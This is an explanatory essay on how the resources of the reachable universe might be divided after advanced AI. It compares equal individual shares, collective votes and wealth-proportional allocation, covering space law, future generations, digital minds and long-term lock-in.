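# Votes or Individual Shares: Who Should Decide What Becomes of the Universe's Resources

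## What would be divided, and what a share or a vote would mean

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy of the affectable universe, the part of the universe that anything sent from Earth could ever reach. If advanced AI lets humanity settle other stars and galaxies, someone will have to decide how to use these resources, and the decision may last for a very long time. Proposals for how to decide either give each person a share of the resources to use as they wish or give each person a say in a single plan for all of them.

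Spaceflight today is slow and costly, and people have had little reason to argue over who gets which galaxy. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could alter that. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, might do in years the research and engineering that would take humans centuries. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons why early claims in space could then matter a lot. First, the Sun puts out about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from it, so a country or company that seized resources within the solar system could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Second, almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and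 their first allocation could shape events for a very long time.

Both reasons depend on the forecast that settlement will become easy soon after superintelligence arrives. Forethought suspects that governments ignore the subject because they think very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. Someone who also thinks it that unlikely can reasonably leave the question to later generations.

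### How much there is

The usual figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the sphere inside that distance the affectable universe. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can now observe. Ord multiplies its volume by a recent estimate of galaxy density to get 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the estimate is uncertain. He puts the number of stars between 10^21 and 10^23.

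The division is then simple. About 8 billion people are alive now, and 10 billion is a round figure for the population later this century.

- 20 billion galaxies ÷ 8 billion people = 2.5 galaxies each
- 10^21 stars ÷ 10 billion people = 10^11, or 100 billion, stars each

With Ord's upper figure for stars, the second answer rises to 10 trillion each.

Published star counts differ most often because they cover different regions. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper, puts about 6 × 10^22 stars in the observable universe, most of which nobody from Earth could ever visit. The affectable universe has about 4.5% of that volume, which would leave about 2.7 × 10^21 stars, near the bottom of Ord's range. Estimates also depend on which galaxies astronomers include. The same paper uses a figure of about 170 billion bright galaxies, whereas Ord's method gives 400 billion galaxies of all kinds for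 the same region. And because galaxies merge, a count of distant galaxies as they looked billions of years ago differs from a count of those that exist now. Given these differences, a safe estimate for the affectable universe is at least 10^21 stars.

All these numbers are upper limits on what settlers could use. The distance they can reach is proportional to their speed, so the volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach a thousandth of the total, which is 20 million galaxies, or one for every 400 people now alive. That would still come to about 100 million stars each for 10 billion people. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies. The boundary depends on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that the limits might not hold if dark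 energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, doesn't behave as that model assumes.

Waiting to divide the universe's resources would lose very little of them. The expansion of space puts about three galaxies out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion of the total, and Ord calculates that even a million years of delay would lose only about 0.02%. A century spent arguing over the division would lose about 300 galaxies out of 20 billion. Any need to hurry would have to come from rival claimants.

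### Shares, votes and five questions

If the universe's resources were divided into individual shares, each person alone would decide how to use their own share. With 8 billion people and equal shares, each would control one part in 8 billion. In a collective decision, people would instead vote on a single plan for all the resources, so each person would have a very small influence over the whole and no portion of their own.

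Suppose that 60% of people want the galaxies full of cities and 40% want them left wild. If everyone gets an equal share and no one trades, about 60% of the galaxies get cities and the rest stay wild. With a simple majority vote, the 60% can put cities everywhere. They could also vote for a 60–40 split, which would give the same result as equal shares, but the minority would then have its wild galaxies only because the majority agreed, whereas with shares it would need no one's permission.

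"Equal shares for everyone" and "let everyone vote" are too vague to carry out as they stand. A workable scheme of either kind has to answer five questions.

1. Who counts? The list might stop at people alive on a certain date, or include future generations, or extend to animals and AI systems. Doubling the number of shareholders halves each share. In a collective decision the same choice fixes the electorate.

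2. What does the claim entitle its holder to? A deed to particular galaxies is a different thing from a fixed fraction of whatever settlers manage to reach. Galaxies vary enormously in size, and even at the speed of light a fleet would need about 30 billion years to reach the nearer half of them, so two people with 2.5 galaxies each could hold very unequal property. A vote needs the same kind of definition: people might choose the plan itself, or only the body that writes it.

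3. Can the holder sell it? A sellable claim is an individual share that its holder may sell or pledge. An inalienable share is one that its holder may use but not sell, pledge or give away. Sale lets someone exchange a remote galaxy for a thing they want now. It also lets the rich buy up claims, and an equal division could drift towards one in proportion to existing wealth.

4. What may nobody do? A universal prohibition is a rule, such as a ban on torture, that binds every shareholder everywhere. Enforcing one across the affectable universe would be hard. By Ord's account, a ship that travels more than halfway to the edge can never come home, and no signal from it can reach Earth either. Seven-eighths of the volume lies beyond that halfway line, so whoever enforces the rule out there would have to travel with the settlers.

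5. Can anyone revise the division later? A scheme might allocate everything at once and for good. It might instead use staged release, which means allocating part of the resources now and leaving the rest to later decisions.

The answers constrain one another. For example, a buyer will pay little for a claim that a later assembly can cancel, which is a reason to make allocations final in a scheme that relies heavily on trade. That reason doesn't apply if shares are inalienable, but then a holder may have no use for their 2.5 galaxies and no way to trade them.

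### How much more is worth having

Whether a person has any use for 100 billion stars depends on whether their preferences are linear or level off. With a linear preference, twice the resources are always twice as good. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist may have a linear preference, since twice the stars could support twice the lives. When a preference levels off, each addition matters less than the one before, until more makes almost no difference. Most wishes for personal comfort probably level off.

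To illustrate the gap, suppose a linear holder scores one point for every billion stars, and a levelling-off holder with *s* stars scores 100 × *s*/(*s* + 1) points.

| Stars held | Linear holder's score | Levelling-off holder's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 50 |
| 99 | almost 0 | 99 |
| 100 billion | 100 | just under 100 |
| 200 billion | 200 | just under 100 |

If both start with 100 billion stars and the levelling-off holder gives the linear holder all but 99 of them, the levelling-off holder loses less than one point and the linear holder gains almost 100. Adding the two scores together would be meaningless, because each score only compares outcomes for one person. The two holders would also treat risk differently. The linear holder would consider a coin toss between 200 billion stars and none exactly as good as keeping 100 billion, while the levelling-off holder would consider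 it about as good as owning a single star.

These shapes matter for votes as well as for shares. Giving 99 stars to each of 8 billion people would use less than a billionth of the stars in the affectable universe, even on Ord's lowest count. A plan could therefore satisfy nearly every levelling-off wish from a tiny reserve, and the main dispute would be over the rest. Actual people are more mixed than those in the table. The same person can have modest wants for themselves and still care, without any levelling off, about how many others suffer or flourish in places they will never see.

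### Decisions that last

Lock-in is a state of affairs that can hardly be changed for a very long time once it is reached. Constitutions and property titles on Earth do not usually last that long, because rulers die, heirs quarrel and governments fall. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove some of these causes of change by enforcing commitments indefinitely. An AI system that carries out a founding agreement need not be replaced or have its goals change.

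Distance could also produce lock-in. As the affectable universe shrinks, new instructions from Earth can no longer reach the outermost settlements. By Ord's figures, every group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others in about 150 billion years, and the settlers in each will live with whatever rules and values they have by then. But isolation alone does not keep a settlement the same, and Ord also raises the possibility that values drift over such long periods until the original aims have vanished.

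Lock-in could result from a deliberate settlement or from a scramble in which the first arrivals keep what they take. It can be good or bad, since a permanent ban on torture and a permanent dictatorship would both be lock-in. People disagree about whether to seek it or avoid it.

### The law as it stands

The main legal text is the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Article I makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and leaves space free for all states to explore and use. Article II forbids states to make any part of space their own, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Forethought notes that it is still unclear which private uses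 of space resources would break the treaty.

The current dispute is over what happens to space resources once someone extracts them. *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial among states and experts, although several countries, starting with the United States in 2015, have passed laws that permit commercial mining. A working group of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is drafting principles on space resources. SRI (2025), an organisation that sent the group written comments, accepts that nobody can claim sovereignty over an area containing resources, but wants the principles to state that extracting those resources does not count as appropriation, to give investors legal certainty. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) objects that only a few countries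 can currently extract anything, and maintains that space resources should benefit all humankind.

In September 2026 the working group published a consolidated draft. Its principles are non-binding, as *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) explains. The group planned six meetings to negotiate them before the committee's legal subcommittee met in April 2027. At the subcommittee's 2026 session, one delegation called the existing framework effective and saw no need for further binding agreements, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* transcript.

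On 3 November 2026 the White House published *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (2026), a proclamation by President Trump. It describes all of outer space as "the province of all humans" and as open to use and permanent settlement by American citizens, consistent with US law and the country's international obligations. Cowing (2026), in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*, asks what these words add to what treaties have covered for decades. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, notes that the proclamation provides no direction or funding. She also quotes Scott Pace, who ran the staff of the National Space Council in Trump's first term. Pace considers the phrase about all humans consistent with the 1967 treaty but denies that it makes space a global commons in the legal sense, so on his reading being human would not by itself give anyone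 a share in owning space.

The 1967 treaty stops a state from annexing a galaxy, but it assigns no person a share and sets up no vote. Principles written for mining might determine who owns ore after a company has dug it up. Applying that kind of rule to whole galaxies would favour whoever got there first, and Iran's complaint about the few countries able to take part would apply with far more force. Even the ban on appropriation is less secure than it looks, because any state can leave the treaty on one year's notice. The treaty also has no clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything found there, conditional on international agreement, which Forethought suggests including in new space laws.

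## An equal share for every living person

No law now gives anyone a galaxy, so people would first have to settle on a rule for dividing them. Four simple rules are:

- Division by present control: whoever already controls the most wealth and AI systems gets the most.
- Equal division: everyone alive on a certain date gets the same individual share.
- Decision by an aligned AI: people leave all cosmic resources to an AI system that reliably aims at what is good, and it uses them in whatever way does the most good.
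- Reward for contribution: the people who did most to make the arrival of advanced AI go well get the largest shares.

People who expect one of these rules will try to do well under it, so the choice could affect behaviour long before anyone can reach another galaxy.

### What each rule would reward

Dividing resources by present control is roughly what happens if nobody decides anything. If property law stays as it is and the profits of AI systems go to their owners, the owners end up with most of what those systems build and settle. In a harsher version, each party gets what it could win in a fight. Either way, people have a reason to acquire as many AI systems as they can, which takes money and effort away from making the systems safe. The winners might also do nothing good with what they get.

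If an aligned AI decides, no one gains by grabbing AI systems or recruiting followers, because no one gets a share. But people who help make AI safe also gain no more than anyone else. Living people might also reject a plan that gives them no priority over people who don't exist yet, perhaps with good reason. An AI system that maximised total happiness might use the matter in human bodies to make happier beings. Anyone who expected to be replaced would have a strong selfish motive to block the plan, or to enjoy life while it lasted. So the rule does create bad incentives, at least if the AI maximises total happiness.

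Rewarding people for their contributions looks like the best of the four options for motivating people now, since it gives even selfish people a reason to work on AI safety. But someone who once did a great deal of good may do none with a thousand galaxies. Having an aligned AI direct most of the resources, with a smaller part set aside for rewards, could limit the damage. The incentives are also worse than they seem.

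### Gambling for a larger share

Suppose a researcher can launch her own AI project or stand aside. If she launches it, she has a 10% chance of saving the world. If she stands aside, someone else has a 15% chance of saving it. In either case, everyone dies if the world isn't saved. Standing aside is better for everyone, including her, as long as all survivors get the same share.

Suppose an ordinary survivor gets one share and the person who saves the world gets *k* shares. For a selfish researcher with a linear preference, launching is worth 0.10 × *k* and standing aside is worth 0.15, so she launches if *k* is more than 1.5. With a reward of ten shares, launching is worth 1 and standing aside is still worth 0.15, so she readily accepts the extra risk of killing everyone.

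A selfish person whose desire for resources levels off would probably not pursue the reward, because an ordinary share already covers nearly everything they want. So the reward mostly tempts people who want as much control over the future as possible. It tempts them even more if their plans differ from what others want, since they would then get little satisfaction from a world someone else saved.

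Penalties don't solve this, because if the gamble fails, nobody is left to punish or be punished. If the worst a survivor can face is an empty share, people also have a reason to attempt something enormous without caring much whether it will help or harm.

One suggested fix is to reduce a person's share according to the risk they took, so that someone who ran a two-thirds risk of destroying the world would keep only a third. But the researcher's 90% mostly reflects her doubt about whether the plan works at all. If it does work, it would probably have worked almost every time, and a judge looking back would conclude that it had been safe. The judge would instead have to consider what she had good reason to believe beforehand, and avoid giving people larger shares for being overconfident.

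A cap on rewards is simpler. In this example, any cap below 1.5 ordinary shares would remove the temptation. But a cap that low would also leave little reason to make a large sacrifice, such as giving up a fortune to delay a dangerous system, and the result would already be close to equal division.

### The case for equal shares

With equal shares, people don't have to settle on one set of values for using all the universe's resources. One person could use their 2.5 galaxies to stay alive for as long as physics allows, while another could fill theirs with new people and a third could leave theirs empty. People could also choose different economic systems, with those who like markets settling together to trade and those who dislike them staying out.

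Equality is also easy to agree on. Game theorists use the term "focal point" for an option that people converge on because it stands out, even if few of them like it best. "One person, one share" is short, and inspectors could check fairly easily whether an AI system's instructions follow it. Each refinement, such as a bonus for inventors or extra for the poor, gives people something else to argue about, and while they argue someone may race to build superintelligence and impose their own answer. People who would prefer a different division might still accept this one, because the difference between two reasonable divisions is small compared with the harm of fighting over the universe. But equal votes in a collective decision would be just as good a focal point, so this argument supports equal weight in general rather than equal shares in particular.

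Powerful parties probably would not agree to equal shares. Bargains tend to reflect what each side can do if talks fail, and few if any have given every person on Earth the same weight. A few governments and companies might well negotiate an uneven division among themselves. Defenders of equality answer that an openly unequal deal would frighten those left out into racing or fighting. But that risk gives the powerful a reason to include only the minority of the world's people who are able to race or fight.

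A related hope is that equal shares would weaken the motive to seize control first. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early form of this argument in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wrote that the programmers of a superintelligence "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and he wanted a design that would give people now alive no reason to fight over its starting instructions. To find one, he imagined asking programmers whose values he loathed for advice. They couldn't expect him to favour their side, so the most they could ask was that he count everyone. He thought he should follow the advice he would want them to follow.

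How far equal shares reduce the motive to try to take everything depends on what the strongest parties want. A dictator who cares only about personally owning as many stars as possible gets one part in 8 billion from equal division, so even a one-in-a-million chance of winning everything is a better bet. Governments that care only about their own citizens have less reason to gamble, because equal shares would give Americans about 4% of cosmic resources and Chinese citizens about 18%. If a contest caused no losses and citizens had linear preferences, either government would refuse equal shares whenever its chance of taking everything was higher than its citizens' combined share. Citizens with levelling-off preferences would want far better odds before they gambled.

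Uncertainty about who will lead can also help rivals agree to share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which the United States and China agree to share at least some later resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. The deal would still have to hold after one side pulls ahead. In this sketch, third parties and AI systems that bind each side to its promise help enforce it. Without such enforcement, the leader would have little reason to keep a promise of equal shares.

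### People born later

The main moral objection is that equal division would make people alive today oligarchs over everyone born later, as if all of America's future wealth had been divided among the colonists of 1700. If 8 billion people divide everything and the population later reaches 8 trillion, the original holders would amount to 0.1% of that population, and everyone else would depend on gifts, wages or inheritance.

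The shares also wouldn't stay equal as families passed them on. After three generations, a family with one child per generation would have one heir with a full share, while a family with four children per person would have 64 heirs with a sixty-fourth of a share each. Sales could widen the gaps sooner, and *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to wealthy people buying up other people's galaxies.

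Shareholders would also carry their values forward. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would still have recoiled from interracial marriage. If the people of 1800 had received permanent ownership of the galaxies, their views on such matters would have governed most places where anyone would ever live, unless they or their heirs changed their minds.

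A defender of equal division can reply that living people are entitled to pursue what they want, and that anyone who wants resources kept for future people can set them aside from their own share. Demanding part of other people's shares breaks off cooperation and invites them to make demands in return. This is a good reply to a living altruist who wants to use the neighbours' galaxies, but it doesn't answer the charge of oligarchy, because it assumes that the galaxies already belong to the living, which is the point in dispute. People born later have no share to give from and cannot make demands in return.

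Critics often appeal to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose a rule before they know which person they will be. If there will be 999 later people for each person alive now, we can compare two rules using the earlier scoring for someone with levelling-off preferences, whose score never quite reaches 100 points.

- If each early person gets 100 billion stars and later people get none, someone behind the veil has a 1 in 1,000 chance of almost 100 points, which is worth about 0.1 points.
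- If everyone gets 100 million stars, someone behind the veil is certain of almost 100 points.

A person whose preferences level off as they get more resources would readily choose to include later people. A person with linear preferences would be indifferent, because they value a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 billion stars as much as a certain 100 million. So some people who accept the veil of ignorance might not reject a division among the living.

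The defender can also refuse to go behind the veil of ignorance. One weak reason for refusing is that later people could have minds so altered that no one alive today could have been one of them, which would make the imagined lottery false. But the veil is a test of fairness, not a forecast of where anyone will be born. A white slaveholder in 1800 couldn't have been born one of his slaves either, and it is still fair to ask him what he would have chosen in their place.

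Another reason to reject the veil of ignorance is harder to answer. A person can care about others without caring about everyone equally, and logic doesn't require them to be impartial. The veil will persuade people who already think the rule should be impartial, but it gives others no new reason to agree.

The defender's last reply is that we don't need to promise future people anything now. If there is a sound argument for giving them more, a superintelligence acting for each shareholder will find it and act on it. This may well work for shareholders who would want to follow such an argument. Others might hear it and still keep everything, so future people would get only what shareholders chose to give them.

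One way to give newcomers a claim while keeping individual shares is to tax every share and pass the proceeds on to them. A tax of 1% per century would leave the original holders and their heirs with about 37% of the original shares after 10,000 years. Some body would need the power to collect the tax, and many holders would be out of reach before such a slow tax had redistributed much.

### Copies and like-minded children

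The most direct way to include later people is to give every new person a full share, but that would reward whoever can make people fastest. The main worry is digital minds, meaning machine minds that could think, want things and perhaps have conscious experiences. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind in moments, or copy a human mind that had been moved onto a computer.

Suppose there are 8 billion people and 10^21 stars, so a full share is 125 billion stars. One person makes 999 copies of themselves.

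| | Shares fixed at a date | A share for every new person |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 copies and original together | 125 billion stars | 125 trillion stars |
| Each of the 1,000 | 125 million stars | just under 125 billion stars |
| Each other person | 125 billion stars | just under 125 billion stars |

If every new person gets a share, one person and their copies, a thousand people in all, get a thousand times what that person had alone. Everyone else loses about 16,000 of their 125 billion stars, which they would hardly notice. But if 4 billion people copy themselves this way and the other 4 billion don't, the copiers and their copies hold 99.9% of everything, and each person who didn't is left with about 250 million stars. If all 8 billion do it, each group is back to 125 billion stars but must split them among a thousand members, so everyone would have been better off if nobody had started.

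Fixing the shares at a date stops this race. Each person would get one share at birth, so twins would get one each. Someone who moved to a computer would keep theirs, and copies would have to divide the share or agree on who holds it. The drawback is the oligarchy described above, since the cut-off also excludes ordinary children born even a day after it.

People might also try to raise large families of like-minded children before the cut-off. Defenders of equal division can fairly reply that this won't matter much if superintelligence is close, because children take years to form opinions. But persuasion is faster, and a cut-off doesn't prevent it. A movement that won over a billion people by the chosen date would direct about an eighth of cosmic resources, so equal division would still reward people for spreading their ideals as widely as possible.

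If minds that closely resemble one another were given less weight, a person making copies could get around the rule by changing each one's favourite colour, taste in music and other traits that don't affect its goals. Granting shares only to "genuinely new" people has the same defect, because the easiest way to qualify would be to make minds that are just different enough.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom propose more ordinary controls in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They ask what societies would do if humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They expect that lawmakers would restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to support their offspring or by issuing permits under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might require the original to share their voting power with the copies. They think similar rules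 might be acceptable for digital minds, because these rules would seem reasonable for humans with such powers.

### Claims of AI minds

Even with controls on copying, we would still need to decide what a digital mind deserves once it exists. Shulman and Bostrom set out two principles against discrimination, which together hold that two beings have the same moral status if they work in the same way and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Under these principles, living humans couldn't justify keeping all the shares just because AI minds run on chips or were made in a factory.

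Full equality could be disastrous for humans, however. If a basic income paid every human and digital mind the same amount, a fast-growing digital population would push the payment below what a human needs to survive. Paying for equal benefits instead would be no better for humans, because the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. If digital minds could vote, their majority could rewrite the property system. Shares of cosmic resources would start much larger, and the population would have to reach 10^21 before an equal share fell to one star, but nothing would prevent that under a rule of one share per mind.

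Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise between giving everything to humans and giving everything to digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit of resources. The digital minds would get 99.99% and humans would get 0.01%. For someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view it might be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything. With 0.01% of cosmic resources, each of 8 billion people would still have 12.5 million stars.

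The 90% figure depends on preferences levelling off as people gain more resources. A human who wants as many human lives as possible would regard the compromise as a ten-thousandth as good as having everything. The compromise would also need protection for as long as humans were a tiny minority. The authors suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it, but they also ask whether designing minds to consent is wrong. They point out that genetically engineering children to hold particular attitudes would be more controversial than teaching them those attitudes.

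In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest some minimum amounts for humans, and say the case for them weakens as the amounts rise. At the least, everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. Beyond that, everyone might get a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which is a million stars on the low star count. For 8 billion people, this adds up to 0.0008% of the total. The most demanding minimum is for humans now alive to control a significant fraction, such as 10%, distributed broadly. Split evenly, 10% would be 12.5 billion stars each.

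Bostrom and Shulman also take seriously the idea that the dead have a claim, since the living could carry out their wishes or promote their values. They find it very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. Roughly 100 billion people have died, so if humanity had 10% of all stars, 1% of that would give each of them about 10 million stars. Treating the dead as equal beneficiaries, which Bostrom and Shulman consider possible, would cut a living person's share to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

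AI systems might also have claims based on their history. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to misaligned systems for restricting them for public safety, and to aligned ones for the benefits they provide. If developers saved copies of early systems, people could compensate those systems later, when it was safe. Compensating AI systems in this way comes close to the rule of reward for contribution.

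They say that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds. They accept that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, even if those copies have the same moral status as everyone else. The copies would then share the penalty for their maker's offence, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as equals. But if there were no penalty, the maker would benefit from the offence.

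### A slice of the Sun

Equal shares could begin with the Sun. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a 2026 blog post, sketches a way to give each person one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output. Like Alaska's payments to its residents from oil revenue, these shares are meant to give people an income, in this case if most of the economy runs on spacecraft around the Sun and humans can no longer earn a living in it. The author thinks the idea probably came from the philosopher Will MacAskill's January 2026 appearance on the podcast Win-Win.

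One slice would be about 4 × 10^16 watts, roughly 2,000 times the rate at which all of humanity now uses energy. A person could collect that much sunlight without paying anyone. Someone whose solar panels collected more would have to rent the difference from other people, in these steps:

1. Everyone enters a rental price for their slice in a central database.
2. The state matches each panel owner who is over the limit with the cheapest unclaimed slice.
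3. The panel owner receives a bill, $283 in the post's example, and has 30 days to pay, partly because messages between the outer planets are slow.
4. The money goes to the owner of the slice.

Evasion would be difficult because solar panels are hard to hide. The author admits that the scheme might need a single government for all of humanity. It might also need further laws to protect the sunlight that falls on Earth and to decide who may block sunlight from reaching other people's spacecraft.

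The author worries most that the rules would slow the early development of solar power in space. If one company collected 1% of the Sun's output today, whatever it sold would become extremely cheap, so a legal obstacle would hurt everyone. The matching system might prevent most of that harm. As long as 99% of slices had no tenant, their owners would undercut one another until the rent fell to almost nothing, unless they managed to fix prices. But with rent that low, people would get no useful income from their slices until spacecraft were using most of the sunlight, and they might lose their jobs long before that.

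This scheme shares two weaknesses with larger ones. If owners could choose their tenants, solar companies might hire only people who agreed to rent them a slice at a discount. A rule that any slice must go to the next buyer would prevent this, but it would also take away some of the owner's freedom. The post also describes a digital person who makes a million copies of themselves, does business with the new slices and then archives all the copies but one. If each copy were entitled to a slice, that person's share would rise from one nine-billionth of the Sun to about one nine-thousandth.

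A reader who commented on the post suggests skipping the rent and having people assign their slices of the Sun directly to projects they support. Projects then wouldn't need to make money to pay for their sunlight. The reader's reasoning is that nobody on Earth can use a slice directly and that spending the rent on oneself would mean absurd luxury, while large projects, such as making Mars habitable or sending a colony to Alpha Centauri, could use the energy.

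The reader concedes that this gives up many of the advantages of a market, such as being able to tell from prices which projects are wasting energy. It also doesn't help people who need the rent to live on, and helping them was the reason for dividing the Sun. A person could assign most of a slice and rent out the rest. One slice is 2,000 times the energy the whole world now uses, so the rent from a very small part of it might be enough to live on once sunlight had a price.

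## Shares in proportion to existing wealth

If property rights survive and nobody agrees on another rule, people would get cosmic resources roughly in proportion to the wealth they already have. Some people in and around the AI industry already talk about one day trading company stock for moons and galaxies. Turning money into galaxies would require some later step, such as an auction or a law that lets settlers keep what they reach.

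### Stars per dollar

A short online essay, *If the stars were given out today*, works out what everyone would get if that step happened now. It assumes $450 trillion of personal wealth and 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each.

- 2 × 10^21 stars ÷ $450 trillion = about 4.4 million stars per dollar

The world has become richer since then. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* covers 56 markets with over 92% of the world's wealth, and its figures add up to about $518 trillion at the end of 2025. That lowers the rate to about 3.9 million stars per dollar. Economic growth doesn't make more stars, so the number a person gets depends only on their fraction of total wealth.

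| Wealth | Number of adults | Share of all wealth | Average stars per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 1.62 billion | 0.6% | 7.7 billion |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 1.58 billion | 12.2% | 150 billion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 588 million | 38.8% | 1.3 trillion |
| Over $1 million | 58 million | 48.4% | 17 trillion |

The median adult owns a little over $10,000. An adult with exactly $10,000 would get 39 billion stars, or about two-fifths of a galaxy. Dividing the same stars equally among 8 billion people would give each person 250 billion, and a person would need about $65,000 to get that many in proportion to wealth. Most adults own less than that, so most would get more stars from equal shares.

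If shares were proportional to existing wealth, someone whose debts equal their savings would get no stars, and neither would most children. The essay suggests that, with so many stars, it is hard to imagine anyone's appetite going unsatisfied, but its averages obscure the people who own nothing.

Elon Musk is at the other end. NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026) put his fortune at more than $900 billion on 3 December, which would give him about 35 million galaxies at 3.9 million stars per dollar. His share would depend heavily on the date chosen. The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026) reported that he gained $65 billion in a single day in October, which took him to $1.04 trillion. He would have received 40 million galaxies then, including 2.5 million from that day's gain.

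If settlers never leave the Milky Way, a person gets one star for about every $5,200 of wealth. The median adult then gets about two stars, and Musk gets about 170 million.

### What a galaxy might cost

Dividing the number of stars by the number of dollars assumes that people would spend all their wealth on stars. In an auction, they would want to keep some money for other things. One rough guess is that an average galaxy would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today.

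The upper figure assumes that all the galaxies together are worth as much as everything people now own. With about $500 trillion of assets and 20 billion galaxies, each galaxy would be worth $25,000. If we count only the roughly $260 trillion that people can readily invest, each would be worth $13,000.

The lower figure assumes that the galaxies together sell for 1% of the world's assets, or $5 trillion. If they sold for less, a small group could buy nearly all of them. Whoever held power a thousand years later might see what the galaxies were worth, declare the auction unfair, and cancel the sales or shoot down the buyers' probes.

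The worry about unfairness is reasonable. At $250 a galaxy, one person with $900 billion could buy 3.6 billion galaxies, or 18% of the total, if spending that much didn't push up the price. But this worry doesn't guarantee a minimum price. Buyers who expect a later government to cancel their purchases will offer less, which could push the price below $250. There would be a minimum price only if the sellers refused low bids because they wanted the sale to last.

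The price within the range would depend on what buyers cared about. Some would value a galaxy 10 billion light years away almost as much as one 5 million light years away. Others would pay extra for a near one, especially if they wanted to exchange messages with it. People who wanted to keep living traditional human lives might pay almost nothing for either.

A low price would suit people with linear preferences. At $250 per galaxy, one of them could buy 400 galaxies for $100,000, while people with levelling-off preferences kept their money for other things. A millionth of the affectable universe, or 20,000 galaxies, would cost between $5 million and $500 million, depending on the price per galaxy. If the auction raised $5 trillion and the organisers shared it equally, each person alive would receive $625, including those who couldn't afford to bid.

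These prices are in today's money and assume that the buyer's investments grow as fast as the world's total assets until the auction. That condition is hard to meet, because new companies and new owners dilute old holdings, and over long periods the managers of a fortune often end up with much of it. Most people also might not have access to the investments that grow fastest.

### A few owners for ever

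That last possibility is central to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), in which the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI could remove a limit that has kept inequality in check.

Their argument starts from the fact that a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Similarly, when rich people buy more machines today, each extra machine earns less and workers become more valuable, so accumulating capital doesn't by itself widen the gap in incomes for long. Capital here means everything productive except labour, and its owners have historically received between 20% and 40% of income in developed countries. Once robots can do all the work, extra machines no longer need extra workers. The owners' share of income would then rise towards 100%, and people who lived on wages would have very little to save.

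Wealth is already very unequal. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded stock and the bottom half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their homes, and a cheap house is of no use to a robot factory. A dollar of home equity might therefore buy far fewer stars than a dollar of AI stock, a difference left out of the stars-per-dollar calculation.

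If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses, inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising because rich people save more and can buy into fast-growing private companies that small investors can't. Small advantages compound, so if two equal fortunes grow by 10% and 9% a year, the first will be 2.5 times as large as the second after a century and over 9,000 times as large after a thousand years.

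Nearly everything would eventually belong to those among the richest who saved the most and invested for long-run growth, or to their heirs. Patel, introducing the essay, expected "the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors" to control all the galaxies. As the main remedy, the two propose a steep worldwide tax on capital.

This process can't continue in the same way once every galaxy has an owner, because each owner can then gain only at another's expense. Trammell and Patel also accept that natural resources, which now earn about 5% of income, would presumably earn nearly all of it once technology is close to its limits. That income would go to whoever owned the galaxies. Dividing the galaxies by wealth early would therefore roughly preserve today's inequality, while doing so late might preserve much greater inequality. Dividing them equally before technology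 nears its limits could undo much of the earlier concentration of wealth.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers a simpler route to the same kind of lock-in. If everyone has an equally good AI system managing their money, everyone earns the same return and shares of wealth stay fixed. If medicine also ends ageing, a small number of immortal trillionaires could control most cosmic resources forever.

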